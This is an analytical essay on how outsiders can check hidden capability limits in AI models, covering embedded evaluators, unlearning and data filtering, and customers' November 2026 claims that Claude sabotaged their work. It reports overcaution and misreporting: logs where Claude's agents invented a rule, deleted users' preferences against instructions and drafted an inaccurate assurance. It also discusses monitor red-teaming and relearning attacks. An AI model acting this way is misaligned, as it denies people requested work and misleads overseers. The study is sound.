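Classifier rules and deployment settings would show the inspector what triggers a restriction, what happens next and which customers are exempt. They can also reveal a rule that has never affected anyone. A single developer found the decoy tools in Claude Code by reading the leaked source, which suggests how much this kind of inspection can uncover. But a company can change a setting in minutes, so the inspector also needs the history of changes. The hidden version of the Fable 5 limit was probably in service for about two days, and an inspector who checked only the current settings once a quarter could easily have missed it.

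An inspector can use logs to see what the rules did in practice, and could estimate how many flagged requests were harmless by checking a random sample. The inspector can also learn from staff and their internal messages why and when the company decided to impose a limit, which is the evidence missing from the dispute over Fable 5.2.

### Whether anyone inspected the hidden limit

It is unclear whether any outsider examined Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development before the release. In the system card's general section on external testing, Anthropic says it ran most evaluations in-house and had outside evaluators test versions of the model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Neither that section nor the revised section on the new safeguards mentions an outside test of the limit.

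METR did test the underlying model's ability to do AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached the company's threshold. But evaluators want the limit switched off when they measure that ability, so they can test it thoroughly without learning how the limit affects customers.

Outside experts spent days attacking Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, so the company knew how to commission such a test. It may have skipped one for the hidden limit because it was in a hurry or thought the risk was smaller. It may also have had a test done and not mentioned it in those sections.

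### METR's access to Anthropic

METR used to have much less access than this. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it says people should not think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It did that early work under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and lacked the access a proper evaluation needs.

By contrast, under the arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow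 categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic also listed what evaluators in general need, including access to information about how the models were trained and how their safeguards work. An inspector would need that access to look for another hidden limit. Since METR may report on the company's practices, it could presumably publish a finding that Anthropic was weakening answers without telling anyone.

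METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. There are good privacy reasons to withhold customer data. But requests that a classifier has flagged are customer data, so METR could probably read the rules for a restriction and still be unable to check whose work it had affected. Anthropic might address this by asking some customers for permission to share their flagged requests, or by letting METR run the classifier on public examples of machine-learning work.

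METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. The lowest is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

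Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes. The biggest difference is probably that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no regulator requires it to keep METR there.

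### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would also get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and they are considerably narrower than Anthropic's.

| Inspector | What it examines | Access | Publication |
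|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, with tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
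| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models and documents | No results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without much further detail | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

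Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company from gossip, but it makes it harder for an inspector to report why OpenAI restricted something, since the reason may exist only in people's memories.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, on two gaps in the assessors' access. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Von Arx values talking to employees because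 they point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's former technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers in October, citing their handling of sensitive information, an account they dispute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

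For hidden limits, what the assessors examine matters more than any of this. All four are looking for models that deceive OpenAI. As Mowshowitz points out, none of them has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI were secretly lowering the quality of answers on some topic, all four could do their jobs very well and never discover it.

### What inspection has turned up so far

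There is decent evidence that outsiders with inside access find things the companies have missed. METR's *Updates* page describes two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. One took place at Anthropic in March, and the other at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research. Each uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Reviews can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

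In its review of 20 October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

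METR had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published material would therefore have been too optimistic, and could not have known it. This is about the best support for outside inspection, although it concerns monitoring rather than restrictions on users. Readers also have to accept METR's judgement of examples they can't see.

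Readers have to take even more on trust in METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers how much access it had and whether its findings depended on redacted material.

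Terms like those would work badly for a hidden limit. METR might write that Anthropic restricts a certain topic, and Anthropic might redact the topic, arguing that naming it would help attackers. Readers would benefit somewhat from learning that a limit exists, but the engineer could not tell whether it covered distributed training. The narrower redaction rights that Anthropic announced for the embedded team should be better, if the categories it may redact don't include the subjects of its safeguards.

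### Leaks, dependence and trust

The companies worry that inspectors will carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion in October included having employees watch inspectors work and barring inspectors from working at two companies at once. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

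A leak about a safeguard could do a different kind of damage, because someone who obtained a classifier could rehearse disguised requests on it without sending any to the developer. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets will attract more such attempts. Working on the company's own computers, as the team at Anthropic does, reduces the danger.

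Evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to fix. Evaluators have nothing to evaluate if companies stop inviting them, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that they know this even if nobody says it. The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how this dependence can affect a report. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July, OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

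The researchers then edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, The Indian Express reports. They stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed except the non-public information OpenAI redacted. To their credit, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents partly shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction. This is a fairly direct admission that their dependence on developers influenced what the public read.

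METR's finances raise similar doubts. METR declines funding from AI companies but says on its home page that they give it access and tokens, which amounts to free use of their models. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that some of METR's funding traces back to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without checking it, and Moskovitz has said he gets no personal benefit from the shares. METR's October review is some evidence that it doesn't go easy on Anthropic, but a user who distrusts Anthropic may still have no particular reason to trust METR.

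More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Those conditions would make evaluators less dependent on developers. Letting a public body choose the inspectors, or adding a second team that has never worked with the first, would do more to build trust.

An inspector's findings would not reach the engineer in time, because even a well-placed inspector reports weeks or months after the fact. But the inspector can find out whether the company always sends the notices it promises.

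## Do published descriptions match what was removed?

A company can misdescribe a limit without lying. It may have tried to remove a subject from a model, run the usual tests and got the results it hoped for, while the model kept the knowledge in a form those tests couldn't reach. A developer that has deleted the documents about nerve agents can easily believe, and announce, that its model has no knowledge of them. The developer's records can confirm the deletion, but only tests of the model can support the claim that the knowledge is gone.

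Such mistakes complicate one proposed criterion for a legitimate restriction, which is that it should agree with the developer's published documents. Careful researchers working on unlearning have already made such a mistake in good faith.

### Scrambling a subject

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a rough measure of whether a model has knowledge that would help someone build or use a weapon. It also describes a method, now known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), for removing such knowledge.

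A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, its activations. RMU retrains the model until text on the hazardous subject produces meaningless activations at one chosen layer, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then have only scrambled numbers to work with when the subject comes up. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) both explain, the training minimises a loss with two parts:

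L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over hazardous text of ‖M_new(x) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary text of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖²

Here M_old(x) is the chosen layer's activations for a text x in the original model, and M_new(x) is that layer's activations in the model being retrained. The researchers fix u, a random vector of length one, in advance, and c sets how far to push activations in that direction. L_forget is small when the activations for all hazardous texts, whatever their subject, are near the same arbitrary point, c·u. L_retain is small when the activations for ordinary text stay close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of L_retain.

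In one version of their paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and chose the direction less arbitrarily. They told the model it was a novice at, say, penetration testing (breaking into systems to test their security), then told it that it was an expert, and recorded its activations each time. They then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text from their original values in the direction from expert to novice. They found it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update that layer and the two before it. The hazardous text came from biology papers and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia.

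The table gives the scores of that version on two models that anyone could download. All columns except the last are percentages, and a model that guesses gets 25%.

| | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
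| Yi-34B after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

Zephyr's scores on hazardous questions fell almost to the level of guessing, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.5 points. But MMLU averages 57 subjects, so large losses in a few of them barely change the overall score. If two subjects each lost 30 points and the rest stayed the same, an equally weighted average would drop by about one point. Zephyr's losses were similarly uneven, as it kept its college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues reported this and wrote that the method removes too much. They did not try it on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

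### Facts that came back

Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was still in the model but missing from its answers. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to pick out the right answers from the model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack that searches for wording to get past a model's defences. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The attack was tested on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, but together with the probe results it was reasonable evidence for their conclusion that unlearning had done more than superficially mask the knowledge.

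The method's design already gave reason to doubt that the facts were gone, though. Its loss is small once one layer's activations are scrambled, whether or not the network still holds the facts, and the method leaves most of the network's weights unchanged.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a harder test. Suppose a developer has tried to remove a hundred people's birthdays from a model. A tester retrains the model on eighty of them and then tests it on the other twenty. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so if the model gets most of the twenty right, the information must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger applied this kind of test to several unlearning methods, including RMU, and recovered 88% of the models' original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining.

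That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns some accuracy. A model that started at 65.5% on a four-choice test, as Zephyr did in biology, would return to about 58%. Its margin over the 25% expected from guessing would then be roughly four fifths of what it was originally. A model retrained from scratch without the facts could not have done this, so the methods fell well short of the strict definition of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues defend.

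Deeb and Roger also found that models seemed to lose facts more thoroughly when they had learned them in a later round of fine-tuning. Researchers who test unlearning by teaching a model invented facts and then removing them may therefore get better results than they would with real knowledge.

Whether knowledge is gone or just very hard to reach makes little difference to an ordinary customer of a closed model, but it matters to anyone who can train the model further, which includes everyone once the weights are public. A developer that writes "removed" in a system card when it means "suppressed" gives regulators the wrong idea of what would happen if the weights leaked.

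### Unlearning research since 2024

Later work has mostly studied the side effects of unlearning. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* found that unlearned models can fail when a harmless question contains even one word from the forgotten material. The researchers liken this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and reduce the effect by adding random noise during training. A history student who mentions smallpox in a question about the Aztecs might cause such a failure, and the developer would miss it if they tested hazardous and harmless questions separately.

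*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, addresses this weakness in earlier tests, which typically compared subjects that had little in common, such as bioweapons and general trivia. *BLUR* combines forgotten and retained material in the same questions and adds data to check how easily a model relearns what it forgot. Existing methods did much worse on it, and simple methods did better on average than newer ones.

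*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the damage to RMU's random push, which treats all features of the activations alike, including those that harmful and harmless knowledge share. It proposes choosing which features to disturb. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* describes another variant, which adjusts the strength of the push, c, to the size of the activations.

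These changes could make an unlearned model more pleasant to use, but they don't by themselves show that the facts are gone from its weights. A developer that claims in 2026 to have removed the facts still needs the result of a test like Deeb and Roger's.

### What filtering prevents

Filtering a subject out of the training data should support a stronger claim of removal than suppressing it later, because the model is never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the EleutherAI project on data filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then tried to teach the filtered ones the missing material.

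The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, about the length of a couple of thousand books. Safeguards added to a finished model had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of training meant to undo them, and filtering outperformed the ones the team compared it with by more than a factor of ten. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

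However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. It was therefore accurate to say that the models had not learned the subject, but it would have been false to say that they couldn't help with it. This distinction matters more for a commercial assistant that searches the web and reads uploaded papers than for a laboratory model without those tools. The models' resistance to retraining is also limited, because anyone with enough text and computing power can teach them the subject from scratch.

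It is uncertain how far the result extends to much larger models, which are better at working things out from related subjects. Hacking is a particularly hard case because so much of it is ordinary programming used for a different purpose.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model more than 400 times the size of EleutherAI's. Moonshot places it in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had noticed that material on cyberattacks and tasks in finding software flaws had got into two stages of training. These were mid-training, which follows the main pretraining phase, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the material from both stages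 and kept general coding.

The company then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unfiltered version scored 90.5% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the filtered version scored 81.0%. The Next Web (2026) gives 33% for the model's predecessor.

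The best part of this disclosure is the comparison with an unfiltered version, which shows that filtering had a real effect. It doubled the model's distance from a perfect score, from 9.5 points to 19. Without the filter, Moonshot's new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor, and filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. Someone who read only that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability could easily conclude that it was worse at hacking than its predecessor, when it is far better.

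Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a modest promise if the frontier includes closed models. Government institutes had tested the earlier Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind. A developer that far behind could keep the promise for a while without removing anything, and the promise allows more hacking ability each time the leading models improve. The UK's institute warned that even open models behind the frontier create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

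Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Anyone with the weights can measure what the model does, including at harmless programming and defensive security work, but can't check the 90.5% figure without the unfiltered version. The most useful missing number is how much further training would restore the lost ability, and neither The Indian Express nor The News reports a test of this. EleutherAI's result suggests that filtering might make the ability hard to restore, but its models had very little relevant knowledge to build on, while K3.1 Pro already scores 81%.

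Anthropic made a similar announcement about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training. Given Kimi's 81%, a customer should conclude little from that omission about what the model can do. Anthropic evidently didn't think the omission was enough, because it also screens requests to Opus 5 and sends those it flags as cybersecurity risks to Opus 4.8.

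### The training limit on Fable 5.2

The limit Anthropic built into Fable 5.2 in November is harder to check than Moonshot's. Help Net Security names improving model architectures and optimising chip code as two of the restricted skills. Fable 5.2 is roughly level on these with Opus 5.5, the cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for most work.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) that Anthropic said it wanted to restrain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, without hindering ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. The line between restricted and permitted work is unclear. A graduate student who tests a small change to a model's architecture is doing traditional machine-learning research by most people's standards, but is also trying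 to improve an architecture. The engineer with the stalled training run can't tell from the two examples whether distributed training is restricted.

Results on ordinary programming mostly support Anthropic's assurance. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 45.5% for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists small gains on two other programming tests and one clear loss on ProgramBench, where Fable 5.2 scored 85.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%. The limit may not have caused that loss, but the gains don't prove that the limit was harmless, since Fable 5.2 might have gained more without it.

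A comparison with Opus 5.5 has the same problem on the restricted skills. It helps customers judge roughly what they are getting, but not how much Anthropic withheld. For that, they would need the scores of a version trained without the limit, as in Moonshot's comparison. The closest known substitute is the stronger early version that METR tested, though it may have differed in other ways too.

METR's findings about that early version can also mislead. METR tested what it called Model 3 Early, but in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the name "Claude Mythos 5.2" appears in square brackets. The passages say the model solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. A reader who overlooks the brackets could credit the released model with results it might not match.

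Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 sometimes stopped work early, which might or might not be a side effect. According to iXBT's description of the system card, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Later tests showed that changes to the model's instructions and the software around it could reduce these early stops.

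One would expect a clumsy limit on research skills to produce roughly this behavior, a model that gives up on research before the first experiment. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic offered another explanation in late November, while rejecting accusations that the company had trained Claude to sabotage users. He said that during long tasks the model sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them too strictly, and that models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5, also do this. If he is right, the limit is probably not the main cause. Opus 5.5's rate on the same research tasks would help settle the question, but iXBT doesn't give it.

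### What a checkable disclosure contains

These cases suggest what a developer would have to publish before outsiders could test its description of a limit. The table compares what is known about three of them.

| | RMU's early version, CUT | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Biosecurity and cybersecurity, with public test questions | Cyberattack material and tasks in finding software flaws | AI research skills, with examples |
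| Method | Full loss function and code | Removal from two stages of training | A change in training |
| Scores before and after | 65.5% and 29.3% in biology, for Zephyr | 90.5% and 81.0% | About level with Opus 5.5 afterwards |
| Nearby harmless topics | Virology and computer security fell sharply | General coding kept | Ordinary coding, hardware work and traditional research meant to be unaffected |
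| What remains | Little that probes could find, but later tests of RMU recovered much more | 81.0% on the hacking test | About as much ability as Opus 5.5 |

The topic has to be defined precisely enough that two people would sort the same request the same way. A list of examples that fall inside and outside the topic helps more than a general phrase, and it should include cases like the student with the small architecture change.

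Readers need to know which method a developer used to understand how the limit could fail. A model trained on filtered data can still use information it finds through a search tool. With unlearning, the main concern is that the knowledge is still in the weights. The phrase "a change in training" could refer to either method or to several others, so readers can't tell which weakness applies.

Scores from before and after are easier to compare across methods as a share of the ability removed:

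share removed = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

For Zephyr in biology this is 36.2 / 40.5, or 89%. For K3.1 Pro it is 9.5 / 90.5, or about 10%, with a chance score of zero because blind guessing won't break into a computer. Both developers could truthfully write that they had reduced a dangerous capability. The "before" score should come from a version that differs only in the restriction, and the developer should name the exact version behind every number. METR's early model and the two versions of the WMDP paper's method show how easily versions get mixed up.

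To show that a limit spares nearby topics, a developer also needs a large enough test. Suppose each version of a model attempts 200 ordinary machine-learning tasks, and the scores are 81% without the limit and 80% with it. The uncertainty on that difference is about plus or minus 8 points, so the limit might have done no harm or lowered the score by about 9 points. Narrowing the uncertainty to 2 points would require about 3,000 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same ones. Some tasks should mix harmless and restricted material, as those in *BLUR* do. The developer should also report each neighbouring subject separately, because a large drop in one, such as virology, could be missed in an average.

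The "What remains" entry should describe what the model can do at its best, with search tools and after a serious attempt at further training. Developers have the most reason to omit this entry, because an honest description is most likely to turn out wrong here. A company that hasn't tested this could still write "we filtered these documents and have not measured how easily the ability returns", which would be a good disclosure of a less impressive result.

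An adequate entry for the engineer might state that Fable 5.2 solved 70% of a set of distributed-training problems before the limit and 45% after it, while Opus 5.5 solved 44%. These numbers are invented, but with real ones like these the engineer could see that Fable 5.2 was little better than the cheaper model for the stalled run, and choose accordingly.

### Keeping the dangerous details back

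Publishing details can help people who intend harm. A full list of the documents a developer removed would show someone trying to build a weapon what to read, and an account of how testers restored an ability would show others how to do the same. Even a score can help an attacker choose between models.

To address this problem, Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous facts, is close to them or forms one component of them. Experts flagged anything sensitive, and in biology and chemistry two more experts checked each question. The team removed 122 biosecurity questions in this way but kept them as a private test. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public score was a decent guide to the knowledge that was too sensitive to publish.

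That result comes from one method and two models, and a developer could break the connection by training against the public questions. Intentionally or not, it might remove only what the test covers. Private questions are therefore most useful when someone other than the developer holds them, such as an evaluator with inside access, who can report whether the two scores still agree.

A developer can publish the topic, the type of method and the scores, and withhold the blocked terms, the removed documents and the classifier. When testers try to restore the removed ability, the developer can publish how much effort they spent and how much ability returned, and give the working details only to inspectors. O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens is one such figure. A regulator can use it to judge how well the filter holds, and publishing it doesn't show an attacker which texts to use.

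Some attackers will still learn from a published score that a model is worth their time. With open weights they can find that out by testing the model, so Moonshot revealed very little by publishing its 81% score. For a closed model, a developer could publish a range and give inspectors the exact score. The case for withholding a score is weakest for Fable 5.2, because a score for optimising chip code would not help anyone do harm. Its main use would be to help Anthropic's competitors decide when to use another model, which they can already do by trying both.

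## Can outsiders tell hidden degradation from ordinary failure?

In the last week of November 2026, several customers concluded that Claude was sabotaging their work. Most of their evidence came from comparing Claude with a rival model or asking the rival to inspect what Claude had done. Anthropic denied the accusation, but it had secretly weakened some answers in June, and many developers no longer trusted much of what it said.

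### The accusations of November 2026

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives the fullest account. On Thanksgiving night Astropulse, who makes image models for pixel art, posted results from two models he was training. The one Claude had helped build still drew broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's new Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed his training runs and built something different from what it told him, although all the tests had passed.

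The next morning Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper, announced that Neon had audited his company's code. Neon had reported that Claude added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating IQ. Hours later Kozloski published a timeline that an engineer had compiled from work logs, Slack messages and the code's history, with a summary written by Neon.

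According to Kozloski, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later, one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another soon did the same with skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. A reviewing agent then recommended that a human decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that the system used all the preferences. Eleven minutes later, it recorded that a seventh of the members it had sampled were left without any usable preference about looks.

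Keeper estimated that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes.

Other complaints had little to do with AI research, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) also noted. Youssof Al Toukhi, who makes mobile games, said Claude had treated a non-binding draft consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60% of his test players. He counted 58 such policies in his game, but his audit attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents.

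Late on Friday 27 November, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He blamed overcaution, the company's term for Claude's habit of inventing rules for itself. He also confirmed that Anthropic had run the hidden limit for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. Screenshots of that policy were circulating again, partly because the original system card was still on Anthropic's site, with no changelog marking it as out of date.

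A denial about training doesn't cover everything a developer can do at runtime. Anthropic had partly addressed this in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Breunig quotes at length in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026). The company listed the skills that its training limit did not affect, such as ordinary coding, and said it does not alter "these capabilities" while serving the model. Read strictly, that assurance leaves out the research skills Anthropic had limited. For a few topics in that area, such as low-level code for certain unusual chips, it promised a visible fallback to Claude Opus 5.

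The Keeper logs are the best evidence in the affair because they show a sequence of decisions, not just a bad result. They make it hard to dispute that Claude's agents overrode an instruction. But that behavior doesn't match any of Anthropic's known limits on AI development. Skin tone in a dating app is not a frontier research topic, and the code lists Opus 5.5 as its co-author, while the new training limit applied to Fable and Mythos 5.2.

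Overcaution explains the logs fairly well. One agent invented a rule and the others treated it as settled. The rule also discarded preferences about freckles because Keeper's model didn't track that feature, which looks more like clumsy programming than ideology. Kozloski could reply that Claude got its caution about race from Anthropic's training, and he would probably be right. That would make Anthropic partly responsible for the mistake, but it wouldn't show that anyone there wanted Claude to override a customer's instructions.

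Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputed even the word "silently". Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences", Crémieux pointed out, and had mentioned this in one line of the summary sent for review. Kozloski answered that only an automated bot had read every line, at a company that ships about a million lines a week. Claude had therefore given some notice, but people were unlikely to see it.

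### Confessions and leading questions

When one user pressed Claude about the Keeper story, it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop." Claude added that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive". The second statement is more useful, because Claude was judging events at another company. Even if Claude had been the model involved, it would have no record of why Anthropic trained it as it did, and it couldn't read a steering vector the way it reads a prompt.

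Breunig, who writes about working with AI agents, observes that a model confronted after a long and disappointing session will almost always apologise. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry about work the model did well. Asking a model for its reasons can still help, because the answer can include an instruction from hundreds of lines earlier that the user has forgotten. If the developer has altered the prompt, the model may repeat the added text. But the user has to check that text, and shouldn't count the apology as evidence.

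Auditing by a rival model has a similar weakness. Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Wappy, a programmer building software to run models locally, asked Neon to find where Claude Opus had "put up unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classed 142 of 413 changes as "security theater". Any large project contains odd limits and unexplained decisions, and both prompts suggested in advance that Claude was to blame for any that Neon found.

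The value of such a verdict depends on how often the auditor would accuse innocent code. Suppose Neon reports sabotage in 90% of projects that contain it and in 60% of ordinary flawed projects. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 2% chance of sabotage should then raise that to about 3%:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 0.03

These rates are invented because nobody has published any. Kozloski could estimate the real rates by removing the authors' names from a mix of projects and giving them to Neon with the same instruction. Some projects would be written by people, some by Neon, and some would contain planted sabotage. If Neon reported sabotage by Claude in projects Neon had written, the 142 changes would be very weak evidence of sabotage.

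An audit can still find real faults. Neon's audit found a defect and led Kozloski to logs that a person could read, and Keeper is restoring the preferences it lost. The word "intentionally" was Neon's guess about the cause.

### Ordinary ways to get worse

Anthropic had twice investigated similar complaints and found causes of its own making. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, it traced weeks of poor answers to three bugs in the systems that serve its models:

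- From 5 August it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August a misconfigured server made some models produce words that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question, or obvious errors in code.
- A change made the same day exposed a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's chips. The system could then discard the most probable next word.

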